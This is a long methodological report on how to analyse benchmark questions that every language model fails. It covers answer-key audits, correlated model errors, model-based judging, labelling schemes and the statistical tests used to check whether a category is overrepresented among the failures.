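Missing material can't be the whole explanation for the 141 failures. If the 17 models had guessed at random on all 2,573 incomplete questions, all 17 would have missed fewer than 20 of them. Something must have led the models to choose the same wrong options. The position of the answer may have contributed. Option A was correct for 45% of the universal failures, compared with 30% of all questions, while the models chose B most often.

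The number of incomplete questions is also less certain than it looks. When Lin and colleagues checked a sample of 90 questions by hand, they found missing material in 1 of 30 easy questions (3%), 5 of 30 medium ones (17%) and 17 of 30 hard ones (57%). The final classification has higher rates for all three groups. The lead curator rechecked every hard question, so the final figure for that group doesn't rest on automated classification alone, but the curator may have applied a stricter standard than the one used for the sample. Some of the 141 questions may have been answerable as they stood.

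The 47 complete questions are more likely to reflect a blind spot that the models share, but their answer keys could still be wrong. Two people reviewed each question in the benchmark before the models answered it, and the reviewers corrected 36 keys. However, the specialist for CFA Level III had passed only Level II, and the specialist for FRM Part II had passed only Part I. The lead curator, who gave every question its second review, had passed CFA Level I. CFA Level III and FRM Part II are also the two stages most overrepresented among the complete hard questions, each by a factor of nearly two. These stages may be harder for models, or the reviewers may have missed more errors in them.

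### When every model chooses the same wrong option

If a dozen models from different companies all choose option B and the key has C, the key may be wrong. To judge how strong that evidence is, the researcher needs to know how much agreement chance would produce. A three-option question has two distractors, so when 17 models all get it wrong, at least nine must choose the same one. If the models chose between the distractors at random, an average of 10.2 of the 17 would choose the more popular one, a share of 0.598. With three distractors, the average share would be 0.454.

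In the finance study, the median share of models choosing the most popular distractor was 0.806 across the 188 questions that every model failed, or about 14 of 17 models. (With 17 answers per question, the median could be 0.794 or 0.824 but not 0.806, so the reported figure is probably slightly off.) All 17 models chose the same distractor on 41 of these questions. If models chose randomly between the two distractors on a three-option question, all 17 would agree about once in 65,000 times.

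The agreement was even stronger among complete hard questions, where a median of 92% of the wrong answers went to one distractor. The two sets of questions overlap and are defined differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, it makes sense that models' answers scatter more when they lack the exhibit and have to guess. If the wrong answers to a question are widely scattered, missing material is a good first thing to check for.

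The medical questions show similar agreement. Of the 107 that all twelve models missed, 94 had at least eight models on the same wrong answer. Random choices would produce this on about 20. Most of those 20 would come from PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, because chance agreement is much more likely with two wrong options than with three.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured agreement between pairs of models on a much larger scale. It counted how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong:

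| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Nearly all pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the Helm questions that both missed.

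Models may agree on the same wrong answer because they share a misconception, since exam writers base distractors on common mistakes. Random choice is therefore a very weak baseline. Agreement above that level shows that one distractor is more attractive than the others, but not why. Figures for how many human candidates chose each option would be a better baseline, where they exist.

The other explanation is a wrong key, because models that solve the question correctly will all give the same answer and be marked wrong. Wrong keys could also make more accurate models appear to agree more often on their errors. Suppose 2% of questions have a wrong key, two models answer all of these correctly, and each model picks at random from three distractors when it doesn't know the answer. If both models miss the same 40% of questions because they don't know the answer, they will agree on 37% of their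 joint errors. If they miss only 4% for that reason, they will agree on 56%, because the wrongly keyed questions now make up a third of their joint errors.

Both leaderboards use questions from MMLU, and Nananukul and Kejriwal cite an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. Wrong answer keys may explain part of the high agreement between accurate models, but they can't explain all of it, because the study also found correlated errors when models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task with no multiple-choice key.

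One PubMedQA question shows how hard it is to tell by counting votes whether the models or the answer key is wrong. It asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of a patient's independence in daily activities, is adequate on its own for judging stroke patients' longer-term outcomes. The key is yes, but all twelve models answered no. Someone has to read the abstract to find out whether it supports that answer or the phrase "on its own" wrongly led the models to it.

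The medical audit also suggests that agreement among models is weak evidence that the answer key is wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 faulted the key for 59 of the 94 questions on which at least eight models agreed (63%), and for 6 of the other 13 (46%). With only 13 questions in the second group, chance could easily produce that difference.

A slightly better clue is how the models' choice changes with their ability. If the key is wrong, stronger models should choose the popular "wrong" answer more often than weaker ones, because it is actually correct. If the models share a misconception, stronger models should eventually choose it less often. But some wrong answers attract only models that know enough to be misled, so a key flagged this way still needs to be checked.

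### The risk of asking a model to check the key

Checking hundreds of keys by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers increasingly give the job to a model. In the medical audit, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the questions from the three groups in random order, without being shown the group or the other models' answers, and chose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then examined every flagged question, and a flag counted only if this reviewer also rejected the key. This reduced the number of flags from 136 to 125.

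Among the 107 universal failures, the reviewer overturned only three of 68 flags. The remaining 65 were for different kinds of fault:

| Verdict on the key | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 18 |
| Outdated | 1 |
| Correct, but another option is equally defensible | 22 |
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 24 |
| No fault upheld | 42 |

Even if every verdict is right, the audit found a wrong or outdated key for only 19 of the 107 questions (18%). The other 46 faults depend on whether a second reading is reasonable, and clinicians might disagree with a model about that.

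The main danger is that the auditor may share the panel's mistakes. Hiding the other models' answers doesn't prevent this, because the auditor can make the same mistakes on its own. At least eight models agreed on an answer to 59 of the flagged questions, and the auditor's own answer matched theirs on 45 of them. The models may have been right on these questions, or they and the auditor may have made the same mistakes.

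Suppose that all models fail 100 questions, of which 30 have a wrong key and 70 are valid. The auditor solves all 30 and half of the 70. On the 35 valid questions it misses, it gives the panel's most common wrong answer 60% of the time, the average rate of agreement on Helm. If it rejected the key whenever its answer matched the panel's most common one, it would correctly reject 30 keys and wrongly reject 21. About four in ten rejections would be mistaken, and each mistake would remove a valid question that the models really can't answer and that may be part of a shared blind spot.

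The same problem affects models that grade other models' answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models judging with their own answers as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

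The 60 control questions in the medical audit don't test for this risk. All twelve models had solved them, so Claude Opus 5.5 could probably solve them too and had little reason to dispute their keys. A more demanding control would use questions that models often miss but whose keys experts have confirmed. If the auditor rejects many of those keys, its other rejections are also doubtful. Adding questions with deliberately wrong keys would test for the opposite error, accepting a bad key.

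Model-run audits sometimes find fewer faults than human reviews do. On SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and Epoch AI's human review of FrontierMath found more errors than the AI-assisted review had flagged. The SWE-Bench Pro agents could also run the code and tests, which gave them evidence independent of their own opinion of the answer. Medical and legal questions usually can't be checked this way. For those subjects, it is safer to have a model choose which answer keys an expert should check first and let the expert decide whether to remove a question.

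### An audit procedure

The following procedure covers the main places where a fault can occur:

1. *Prepare the questions.* Mix the universal failures with a similar number of questions on the same topics that some models solved, and don't tell the experts which are which. Show each question exactly as the models received it, including any images.
2. *Get an answer first.* Ask an expert to answer without seeing the key or any model's answer, and to note whether anything is missing and whether more than one answer seems defensible.
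3. *Check the key.* Show the expert the key and any reference solution. The expert then classifies the key as correct, wrong, outdated or one of several defensible answers. For a calculation, the expert should redo the working instead of only reading it.
4. *Check for missing material.* Compare the question with its original source, looking for lost tables, figures, shared case descriptions, symbols and units.
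5. *Check the wording and translation.* Look for typing errors, unclear references and conditions with two possible meanings. For a translated question, a bilingual reader should compare it with the original, since a single omission, like the missing spots in the Bengali puppy puzzle, can make it unanswerable.
6. *Check the grader.* Submit a correct answer in several different forms and see whether the marking program accepts them all. For a programming task, include a correct solution that differs from the reference solution, because the reference solution will pass even a test that is too narrow.
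7. *Show the models' answers.* Let the expert see the most common wrong answer and the best argument for it. The expert may change the verdict, but the record should keep both the first and the final version.
8. *Get a second opinion.* A second expert repeats the process independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

Experts see the models' answers only at the end of the procedure because the answers can bias them in either direction. A fluent explanation that twelve models agree on may persuade an expert to doubt a correct key, while an expert who distrusts AI may defend an incorrect one. The answers are still worth showing because a model's answer sometimes reveals a flaw that the expert missed.

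OpenAI's engineers followed a similar order on SWE-Bench Pro, judging each task from its description, tests and reference solution before looking at the automated analysis and the models' attempts. But the filter had already flagged every task they reviewed, and "not broken" was never the most common verdict on a task. The filter may have been very accurate, or the engineers may have come to expect faults. Including some tasks that the filter had passed would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

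Experts reviewing a question need to know its specific subject. On GPQA Diamond, people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65%, according to Artificial Analysis, so one expert's disagreement with the key is weak evidence that the key is wrong. A derivation, a published guideline or a cited experiment is much stronger evidence, and the expert should record it with the verdict. The question's date also matters, because the correct answer to a medical question may have changed since it was written.

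If the audit finds a repairable fault in a question, such as a missing table, the researcher should fix the question and run every model on it again. If the answer key is wrong, the researcher only needs to regrade the stored answers. The researcher should remove questions that can't be repaired from the list, and put those the experts still disagree about on a separate list, because removing disputed questions without saying so would hide a judgment that another researcher might make differently.

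Auditing the comparison questions from step 1 as well shows whether faults are concentrated among the universal failures. If 60% of the failures are faulty but only 5% of the comparison questions are, the problem is specific to the failures and the audit has mostly fixed it. If both rates are high, the whole benchmark needs an audit before anyone compares the failures with the rest of it. In the finance study, for example, a quarter of all questions lacked material, so removing incomplete questions only from the failures would leave many calculation questions with missing tables in the comparison group.

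## Sorting the remaining failures into categories

The audit leaves a shorter list of valid questions that every model failed. The researcher then labels these questions to see which kinds appear unusually often. Researchers use two sorts of label, which are easy to confuse. A *demand* label describes what a question requires, such as reading a figure, doing a calculation or knowing a rare fact. A *cause* label describes what went wrong in a particular answer, such as misreading the figure or rounding too early.

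### Demands belong to questions, causes to answers

Suppose a question shows the growth of a bacterial colony on a graph with a logarithmic axis and asks for the growth rate per hour to three significant figures. The curve passes through 2,000 cells at hour 1 and 50,000 at hour 5, so the rate is ln(50,000/2,000)/4, or 0.805. Three models get it wrong:

| Model | What it did | Answer |
|---|---|---|
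| A | Read 2,000 as 3,000, then calculated correctly | 0.703 |
| B | Read both values correctly, but rounded ln 25 to 3.2 | 0.800 |
| C | Read 2,000 as 3,000 and rounded the logarithm to 2.8 | 0.700 |

The question demands a graph reading and a precise number from every model, but the causes of failure differ between models. If the panel had only A and B, this would be a universal failure without a common cause, yet a researcher who labelled only demands might count it as evidence that models can't read graphs.

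Demand labels apply to every item, including those the models solved, so the researcher can check for enrichment, meaning that a category is more common among the universal failures than in the whole benchmark. The researcher can also use the labels to predict results on new items. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents rubrics for 18 scales, such as quantitative reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. Each scale runs from 0, for an item that doesn't need the ability, to 5 or more. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks. Predictions based on these labels were better than those from two methods that don't use readable categories, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not been trained on.

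The volume scale labels length separately, which helps to avoid the common mistake of treating failures on long items as a weakness in arithmetic. Ten easy additions marked all-or-nothing are harder than one because there are more chances to slip, but they need no more skill.

Cause labels are necessary for identifying a shared blind spot, but they can't show that a category is more common among failed questions than among solved ones. For example, 60% of the wrong answers might come from misread figures, but solved questions have no cause of failure to label, so there is no matching percentage to compare.

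*KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, sorted 5,808 wrong answers into 13 types by cause. In 59% of them, the model lacked or misremembered the knowledge it needed. In 30%, it had the knowledge but applied it wrongly. The remaining 11% were invalid outputs or answers to defective questions. A category for defective questions is worth including in any scheme, because without one, labellers have to attribute those failures to the model.

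### Why one label per item is not enough

Many schemes allow only one label per item, which forces a choice for questions like the one about bacteria. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and 20 of them are universal failures:

| What the item needs | Items | Universal failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure only | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| A precise number only | 30 | 3 | 10% |
| Both | 20 | 10 | 50% |
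| Neither | 120 | 4 | 3% |

If the rule is to label every item that needs a figure as "figure", then figure items make up 25% of the benchmark and 65% of the failures, while number items make up 15% of both. The researcher would report that models struggle with figures but have no special difficulty with precise numbers. If the rule puts numbers first, the percentages swap, and the researcher would report that models struggle with precise numbers but have no special difficulty with figures.

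Both conclusions are misleading. Items that need only a figure or only a precise number fail at the benchmark's average rate of 10%, and the higher failure rates come mainly from items that need both. Labelling each item yes or no for each demand keeps all four rows of the table and makes this pattern visible.

The order of the rules mattered just as much with real data in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, the November 2026 study with the spotted-puppies puzzle. The study tested twelve models on mathematics word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked each wrong answer for several kinds of error. These included "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misuses it, and "reasoning drift", in which a solution starts correctly but goes wrong at a later step.

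Half of the 1,546 failures showed evidence of more than one kind of error, nearly always collapse and drift. To give each failure a single label, a program tested for the errors in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common for eleven of them when it was tested first instead. Across all possible orders, collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26% to 76%.

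*ACCORD* (2026), a study of AI agents, offers a compromise for cause labels. A failure can have several causes, but the labeller adds a second only if it made a distinct contribution, and quotes a line of evidence for each. The labeller also picks a primary cause, the one to fix if only one could be fixed. Picking a primary cause works for models A and B above but not for C. Correcting C's reading alone would give 0.800, and correcting its rounding alone would give 0.703, so both errors have to be recorded.

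### How to label the items

As with the choices about collecting answers, the researcher should write the demand definitions before seeing which items the models failed. The definitions need rules for borderline cases, such as whether a table counts as a figure or how many significant figures make a number "precise".

Labellers then label every item or, for a large benchmark, all the universal failures and a random sample of the rest. As in the audit, they shouldn't know which items the models failed. Otherwise they may decide that a decorative figure was essential because the models failed the item.

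At least two people should label the items independently. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), for example, the second annotator practised on separate cases, then labelled 150 failures and 50 steps that had not failed, without seeing the earlier labels or a language model's suggestions. The study also reports agreement between a person and a language model, but only as supporting evidence.

The write-up should report agreement for each category, using kappa to correct for chance, because overall agreement can be high even when labellers can't apply one of the categories consistently. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026), in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, had two people sort 300 answers from small models into six categories. They agreed on 93%, and all 21 disagreements were about whether a correct answer showed enough working. Two model judges agreed on 71% of a different sample of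 600 answers. Their agreement was 90% for answers with no failure but 0% for a category of 36 answers in which one early error supposedly carried through the rest of the solution, so counts for that category would be unreliable.

Labellers assign causes after this, because they have to read the wrong answers first. It still helps to hide the models' names and to let labellers answer "unclear". Each model on the panel needs its own cause label, and if a model gave different wrong answers in different trials, labellers need to read more than one of them. The labels are also only as good as the model's written working, and Oladri and colleagues point out that earlier research has found that written reasoning often doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer.

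### Categories fixed in advance and categories found afterwards

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests AI tutors using published case studies of students with learning and behavioural difficulties. Each of its 2,537 multiple-choice questions shows a conversation with a student and asks which of four strategies fits best. On 17.5% of the questions, or about 444, all eleven models chose a wrong answer. Random guessing would produce this result on about 4% of questions. On 40.3% of these universal failures, all eleven chose the same wrong option.

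The benchmark's creators had already sorted the students into five types of difficulty, so they could group the questions that every model missed into categories that did not depend on the results. Questions about social and interpersonal difficulty had the highest share that every model missed and the lowest share that every model solved. All eleven models were also most likely to give the same wrong answer on these questions.

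This is better evidence for a category than a theme noticed in a list of failures, but it has two weaknesses. First, many students had several difficulties at once, and each received only one label. Second, human reviewers confirmed the label in only 76% of their judgments, and wrong labels tend to make real differences look smaller. For example, if social questions had a 30% rate of universal failure and the others 15%, a group labelled "social" that was only 76% social would have a rate of about 26%.

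Second, each wrong option is a strategy that worked for some other student, and it counts as wrong even if it would also work for this one. Some of the questions that every model failed may therefore have more than one defensible answer, perhaps especially those about social situations. The human reviewers checked other parts of the benchmark, but not the multiple-choice questions.

The format also affected which category looked weak. Academic difficulty was the easiest category for ten of the eleven models when they chose a strategy for an immediate response, but the hardest for all eleven when they had to write a long-term plan in their own words.

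The researchers also looked for categories after the fact, by reading 50 open-ended cases that every model had failed. They describe four patterns, including cases where models comforted a student whose belief needed checking and cases where they helped a student cope with a task that the teacher should have changed. In one case, a student with language difficulties took "5 times more" to mean adding five. The recommended response in the case study was to use simpler words such as "double" and "triple", but the models corrected the answer or explained multiplication.

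These patterns explain much more than a label like "academic struggle" does. But the researchers give no counts, and they found the patterns by reading only failures. The models may explain multiplication just as often when they succeed.

Categories fixed in advance can also be too broad to explain the failures. In Tang's set of brainteasers, the category of self-defeating actions contains both questions that all eight models always solved and questions that none ever solved, so something narrower than the category must make the hard ones hard.

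A list written in advance may leave out important kinds of failure. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) instead built its list from the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets. The list includes errors that researchers have studied little, such as leaving out required details and misinterpreting the question.

Categories that researchers name after seeing the failures often mix different kinds of things. In the statistics exams, models still nearly always failed some questions after the answer key was corrected. *Beyond Accuracy* describes these questions as difficult, dependent on images, or dependent on other questions that the models could not see. The questions in the last group are defective, and calling a question "difficult" only restates that the models failed it. Dependence on images is a real category, but 24 of the 73 multiple-choice questions had images, so some of them would appear among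 the failures by chance.

It makes sense to use both approaches and report them separately. The researcher can test the fixed categories on the existing results, but should apply any category found afterwards to new items before testing it for significance.

### Agreement about the answer but not the error

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* also tested whether people would assign the same cause labels as Claude Sonnet 5. Native speakers of all eleven languages reviewed 179 answers. They and Claude agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct, with a kappa of 0.93. The speakers judged 142 answers wrong, but kappa was only 0.09 on whether those errors were compositional collapse. Both applied that label to 38 answers and neither applied it to 34, while Claude alone applied it to 56 and the speakers alone to 14.

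People could apply the category fairly consistently, at least with the definition and example they had received. A second group of native speakers relabelled the same 142 answers without seeing the first group's labels. On the 121 for which they gave a definite label, the two groups agreed with a kappa of 0.66.

The main problem turned out to be Claude's instructions. When Claude Sonnet 5 received the same instructions as the people, its kappa with the second group rose to 0.64 on the 106 answers for which it also gave a definite label. The original instructions defined the error more broadly, asked for evidence of every kind of error, included no example and told Claude to judge against the answer key. All of these changed at once, so the results don't show which change mattered most.

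The disagreements also exposed a fault in the benchmark. Claude found collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers, which suggested that it was biased towards finding this error. Splitting the results by language and group of problems showed that much of the excess came from two versions of the puppy puzzle, where the ratio was 4.18, compared with 1.17 for the other problems.

The Chinese translations of the puzzle, like the Bengali ones, left out the spots. Without them, the text supports an answer of 11%, but the answer key has 89%. Claude labelled 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers as collapse, while the two groups of speakers gave that label to only 4 and 8. One speaker noted, unprompted, that the text did not mention the spots.

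An automatic check had already compared the numbers in all the translations. It found other faults, such as a Chinese problem that was missing the number of vacant apartments, but it could not find this one because no numbers were missing. Labelling can therefore catch defective items that the audit missed, if someone reads the items on which labellers disagree most.

### Two model judges that agreed on the cause

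Agreement on causes was much higher in a Google benchmark of 544 simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models six times on each question and collected 5,552 wrong answers. For each question that a model got wrong, Claude Fable 5.2 read one of that model's wrong answers and named the main cause. Gemini 4 Carbon then repeated the work. The two judges named the same cause 84% of the time (kappa 0.81). Claude attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and Gemini 72%. The most common specific causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

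The contrast with the other study probably comes partly from the questions. In a pilot, Kelly and colleagues found that questions in broad categories often mixed several skills, so they wrote questions that each test one. For example, one question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. If a model gives the wrong number, miscounting is the obvious cause. The word problems take several steps, and a judge has to decide whether the model noticed something and later dropped it.

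This could also make the agreement less impressive. If a judge can guess the cause from the question alone, the cause labels may be little more than demand labels. A judge could test this by labeling the causes without seeing the wrong answers. If those labels agreed just as well, reading the answers would have added little.

Giving judges the same instructions may make them agree more, but that can't explain the whole contrast. The instructions did matter for Claude Sonnet 5. But in the study of word problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used Claude's original instructions and still had a kappa of only 0.35 with Claude.

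The two studies also compared different kinds of labellers, with the kappa of 0.09 measuring agreement between a model and people and the 0.81 measuring agreement between two models. Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels, but no human annotators validated them, and both judges were among the models being tested. As with answer keys, two models can agree on a cause because they make the same mistake.

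Shared mistakes of this kind are common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, as it is with answers to exam questions.

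*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared model judges with people on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three model judges agreed with one another about how comprehensive an analysis was much more than three people did, with an alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the people. But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the people's average, between 0.16 and 0.33. The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". The models' agreement with one another is no evidence that they were right, although the people's average was itself an unreliable standard because they barely agreed beyond chance.

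The finding about visual perception in *Humanity's First Exam* is better supported, because some of the evidence doesn't depend on the cause labels. The benchmark arranges its questions in groups of four similar ones, and its main score is the chance that a model answers every question in a group correctly four times in a row. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only groups and 64% to 89% on groups with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its score by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 points on visual ones. The small gain on visual questions would make sense if the model had misperceived the images, since further reasoning would start from the same mistake.

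The 73% is still a poor guide to what universal failures have in common. It covers every wrong answer from any of the 18 models, and the two weakest models gave a third of those answers. It also depends on which questions the researchers wrote and kept. Images appear in 58% of the questions, and the researchers kept a question only if at least one model used during development had failed it.

Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failures that the judge examined, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues could not say whether such hedging is a sign of error, because they labelled only wrong answers.

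### A search that found no common theme

Researchers who look for a category may not find one. Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology*, gave 87 questions from a mock exam for British eye specialists to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA in 2023. All four models missed the same nine questions. The researchers compared the nine by subject, theme, sentence structure and grammar, and by whether they required recall or reasoning, but found nothing in common.

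Two researchers labelled every question by subject and type, and a third settled disagreements. Wrong answer keys probably don't explain the failures, because at least three of five expert ophthalmologists chose the keyed answer on each of the nine questions. Two of the nine have a question mark in place of one model's answer, apparently because the model gave no definite answer, so only seven are certain to meet this report's definition of a universal failure.

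Some of the failures may have had no common cause. Given these models' error rates, we would expect all of them to fail about four of the same questions even if their errors were unrelated. The nine questions came from nine different subjects, but the exam covered 18 subjects with fewer than five questions each on average, so it would have been hard for any subject to stand out.

Five of the nine questions required reasoning (56%), compared with 28 of all 87 (32%). This is only a slight hint of a pattern, because a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The researchers warn that their categories could be too small to reveal real differences, and that other ways of sorting the questions might reveal specific weaknesses. The study also left out every question with an image, so it could not detect a weakness in handling images.

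## Testing a category against a small number of questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 20 of which need a figure. Four models attempt every item three times, and eight valid items are universal failures. Five of those eight need a figure. If figures made no difference, we would expect about 20% of the eight failures, or 1.6 items, to need one.

To judge whether five is surprisingly many, imagine drawing eight items at random from the 100. There are about 186 billion possible sets of eight. A set with exactly five figure items combines five of the 20 figure items (15,504 ways) with three of the other 80 (82,160 ways). That makes about 1.27 billion sets, or 0.68% of the total. The same method gives the other probabilities:

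| Figure items among the eight | Exactly this many | At least this many |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.7% | 19.6% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 0.68% | 0.75% |
| 6 | 0.07% | 0.07% |

A random draw would include five or more figure items 0.75% of the time, so the p-value is 0.0075. This calculation is a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which uses the hypergeometric distribution because the items are drawn without replacement.

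The result depends heavily on one or two labels. Suppose a second labeller decides that one of the five failures doesn't need its figure after all, but that one of the solved items does. The benchmark still has 20 figure items, but now only four of them are universal failures, and p rises to 0.049. Two such swaps leave three of eight, and p is 0.20. (If the failures lose their labels and no solved items gain them, p is 0.040 and 0.15 instead.)

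The p-value also doesn't measure how strong the pattern is. If the eight failures are a random sample of similar failures, the exact 95% interval for the share that need a figure runs from 24% to 91%. Nearly all such failures could need a figure, or the share could be only slightly higher than in the benchmark as a whole.

### Many categories, and categories chosen afterwards

The p-value of 0.0075 is valid only if the researcher planned to test only the figures category. Someone who tests ten categories has ten chances to find a coincidence. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With ten tests, 0.0075 becomes 0.075, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

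Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next by nine and so on, and stops at the first result that is not significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of reported findings that are false, which suits a researcher who only wants a list of candidates to investigate. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies either method to every comparison between models, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they chose to report.

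Such corrections can change conclusions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, but only three did afterwards.

Categories that a researcher thinks of after reading the failures are harder to correct for, because nobody knows how many other themes would have seemed just as convincing. Suppose the items have 30 noticeable features, such as a negative in the question or a unit conversion, and each feature occurs in 20 of the 100 items. If the features are unrelated to one another and to failure, the chance that at least one of them occurs in five or more of the eight failures is about 20%. The chance that at least one occurs in four or more is 78%, so a careful reader will usually find something that half the failures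 have in common.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often such themes are right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photos, many showing an object that a small vision model had missed, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a sample of photos that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for that object in general.

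Of the 136 descriptions that could be checked, 51% were correct. Only 35% were correct when the students had seen a random selection of the model's errors, which is most like reading an unsorted list of failures. When the students had seen groups chosen by the better of two algorithms, 73% were correct. These percentages depend on the 20-point threshold and on an old vision model, so they may not apply to language models.

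A description could also fit the examples well and still be wrong. Among descriptions of the groups chosen by the algorithms, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct, compared with 61% overall. A description such as "broccoli on pizza" can fit nearly every error in a group even if the model recognizes broccoli on most other pizzas.

### Items that share a figure, a subject or a level of difficulty

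Fisher's test treats each item as a separate piece of evidence. But suppose the 20 figure items consist of four figures with five questions each, and all five failures are about the same figure. The models may have misread one unusual figure. Counting each figure as one unit leaves 84 units, of which four contain a universal failure and one of those is a figure. Four units chosen at random would include at least one figure 18% of the time.

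The *design effect* estimates how much information is lost when items come in groups. *GYROval* (2026), a paper about measuring cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average group size and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With five items per figure and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 20 figure items provide about as much information as seven unrelated ones (20 ÷ 3).

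*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error of a model's score 3.05 times as large. The variance is therefore about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions estimate the score about as precisely as 1,000 independent questions would. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, the standard error grew by 10%.

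The usual remedy is to resample whole groups instead of single items, as *evalci* does. This needs a reasonable number of groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the minimum for standard corrections. Small benchmarks are a problem even without groups, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

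A category can also be more common among the failures because it overlaps with another property, such as difficulty. Suppose human test results show that 40 of the 100 items are hard for people, and that these include all eight failures and 16 of the 20 figure items. A random draw of eight from the 40 hard items would include 3.2 figure items on average, and five or more about 15% of the time. Difficulty could then explain most of the apparent effect of figures. The same comparison works for subject, for instance if most figures are in physics questions and the models are weak at physics.

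The difficulty ratings should come from people. If they were based on the models' own answers, a shared weakness would look like ordinary difficulty, as it does in the one-skill model. Human results have a similar problem if people also struggle with the figures.

### Why more trials or more models are not enough

The evidence in the example comes from only eight questions, although these universal failures have 12 wrong answers each, or 96 in total. Of those 96 answers, 60 are on figure items. A researcher who treated the answers as independent would expect about 19 on figure items and conclude that 60 is ten standard deviations above chance. *GYROval* uses the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term "pseudoreplication" for the mistake of counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases.

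Miller gives a formula that shows what repeated trials can achieve. If a model attempts each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variance between questions in the model's chance of success and W is the average variance between trials of the same question. More trials reduce only W/K, whereas more questions reduce the whole expression. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Twenty questions with unlimited trials then have a variance of 1/240, the same as 60 questions with one trial each.

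The benefit of repetition is often smaller than that. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs for each. They estimate that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. Adding about 34 problems would narrow the median model's interval by the same amount as unlimited runs. They still recommend two or three runs, because a single run can't separate variation between trials from variation between problems. Researchers looking for universal failures also need repeated trials to find out which items qualify.

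An experiment can run many trials on a single question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model made 20 attempts under each of six sets of instructions, and its success rate ranged from 0% with the bare question to 100% with the fullest instructions. These 120 trials are good evidence about that question, but they can't show whether the same instructions would help with another question of the same kind.

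Adding models has similar limits. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when people in a psychology experiment respond to a sample of stimuli, adding participants usually can't raise the chance of detecting a real effect to 100%. The stimuli are also a sample, and adding participants doesn't make that sample larger. The same applies to models answering benchmark items.

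Adding models to the panel can weaken the test for universal failures, because it can shorten the list of items that every model fails. Suppose a new model solves four of the eight items, and three of the remaining four need a figure. The share of figure items rises from 63% to 75%, but p also rises, from 0.0075 to 0.024.

If a language model grades the answers and is biased for or against certain systems, adding more questions does not reduce the error from that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that only additional judges reduce this error.

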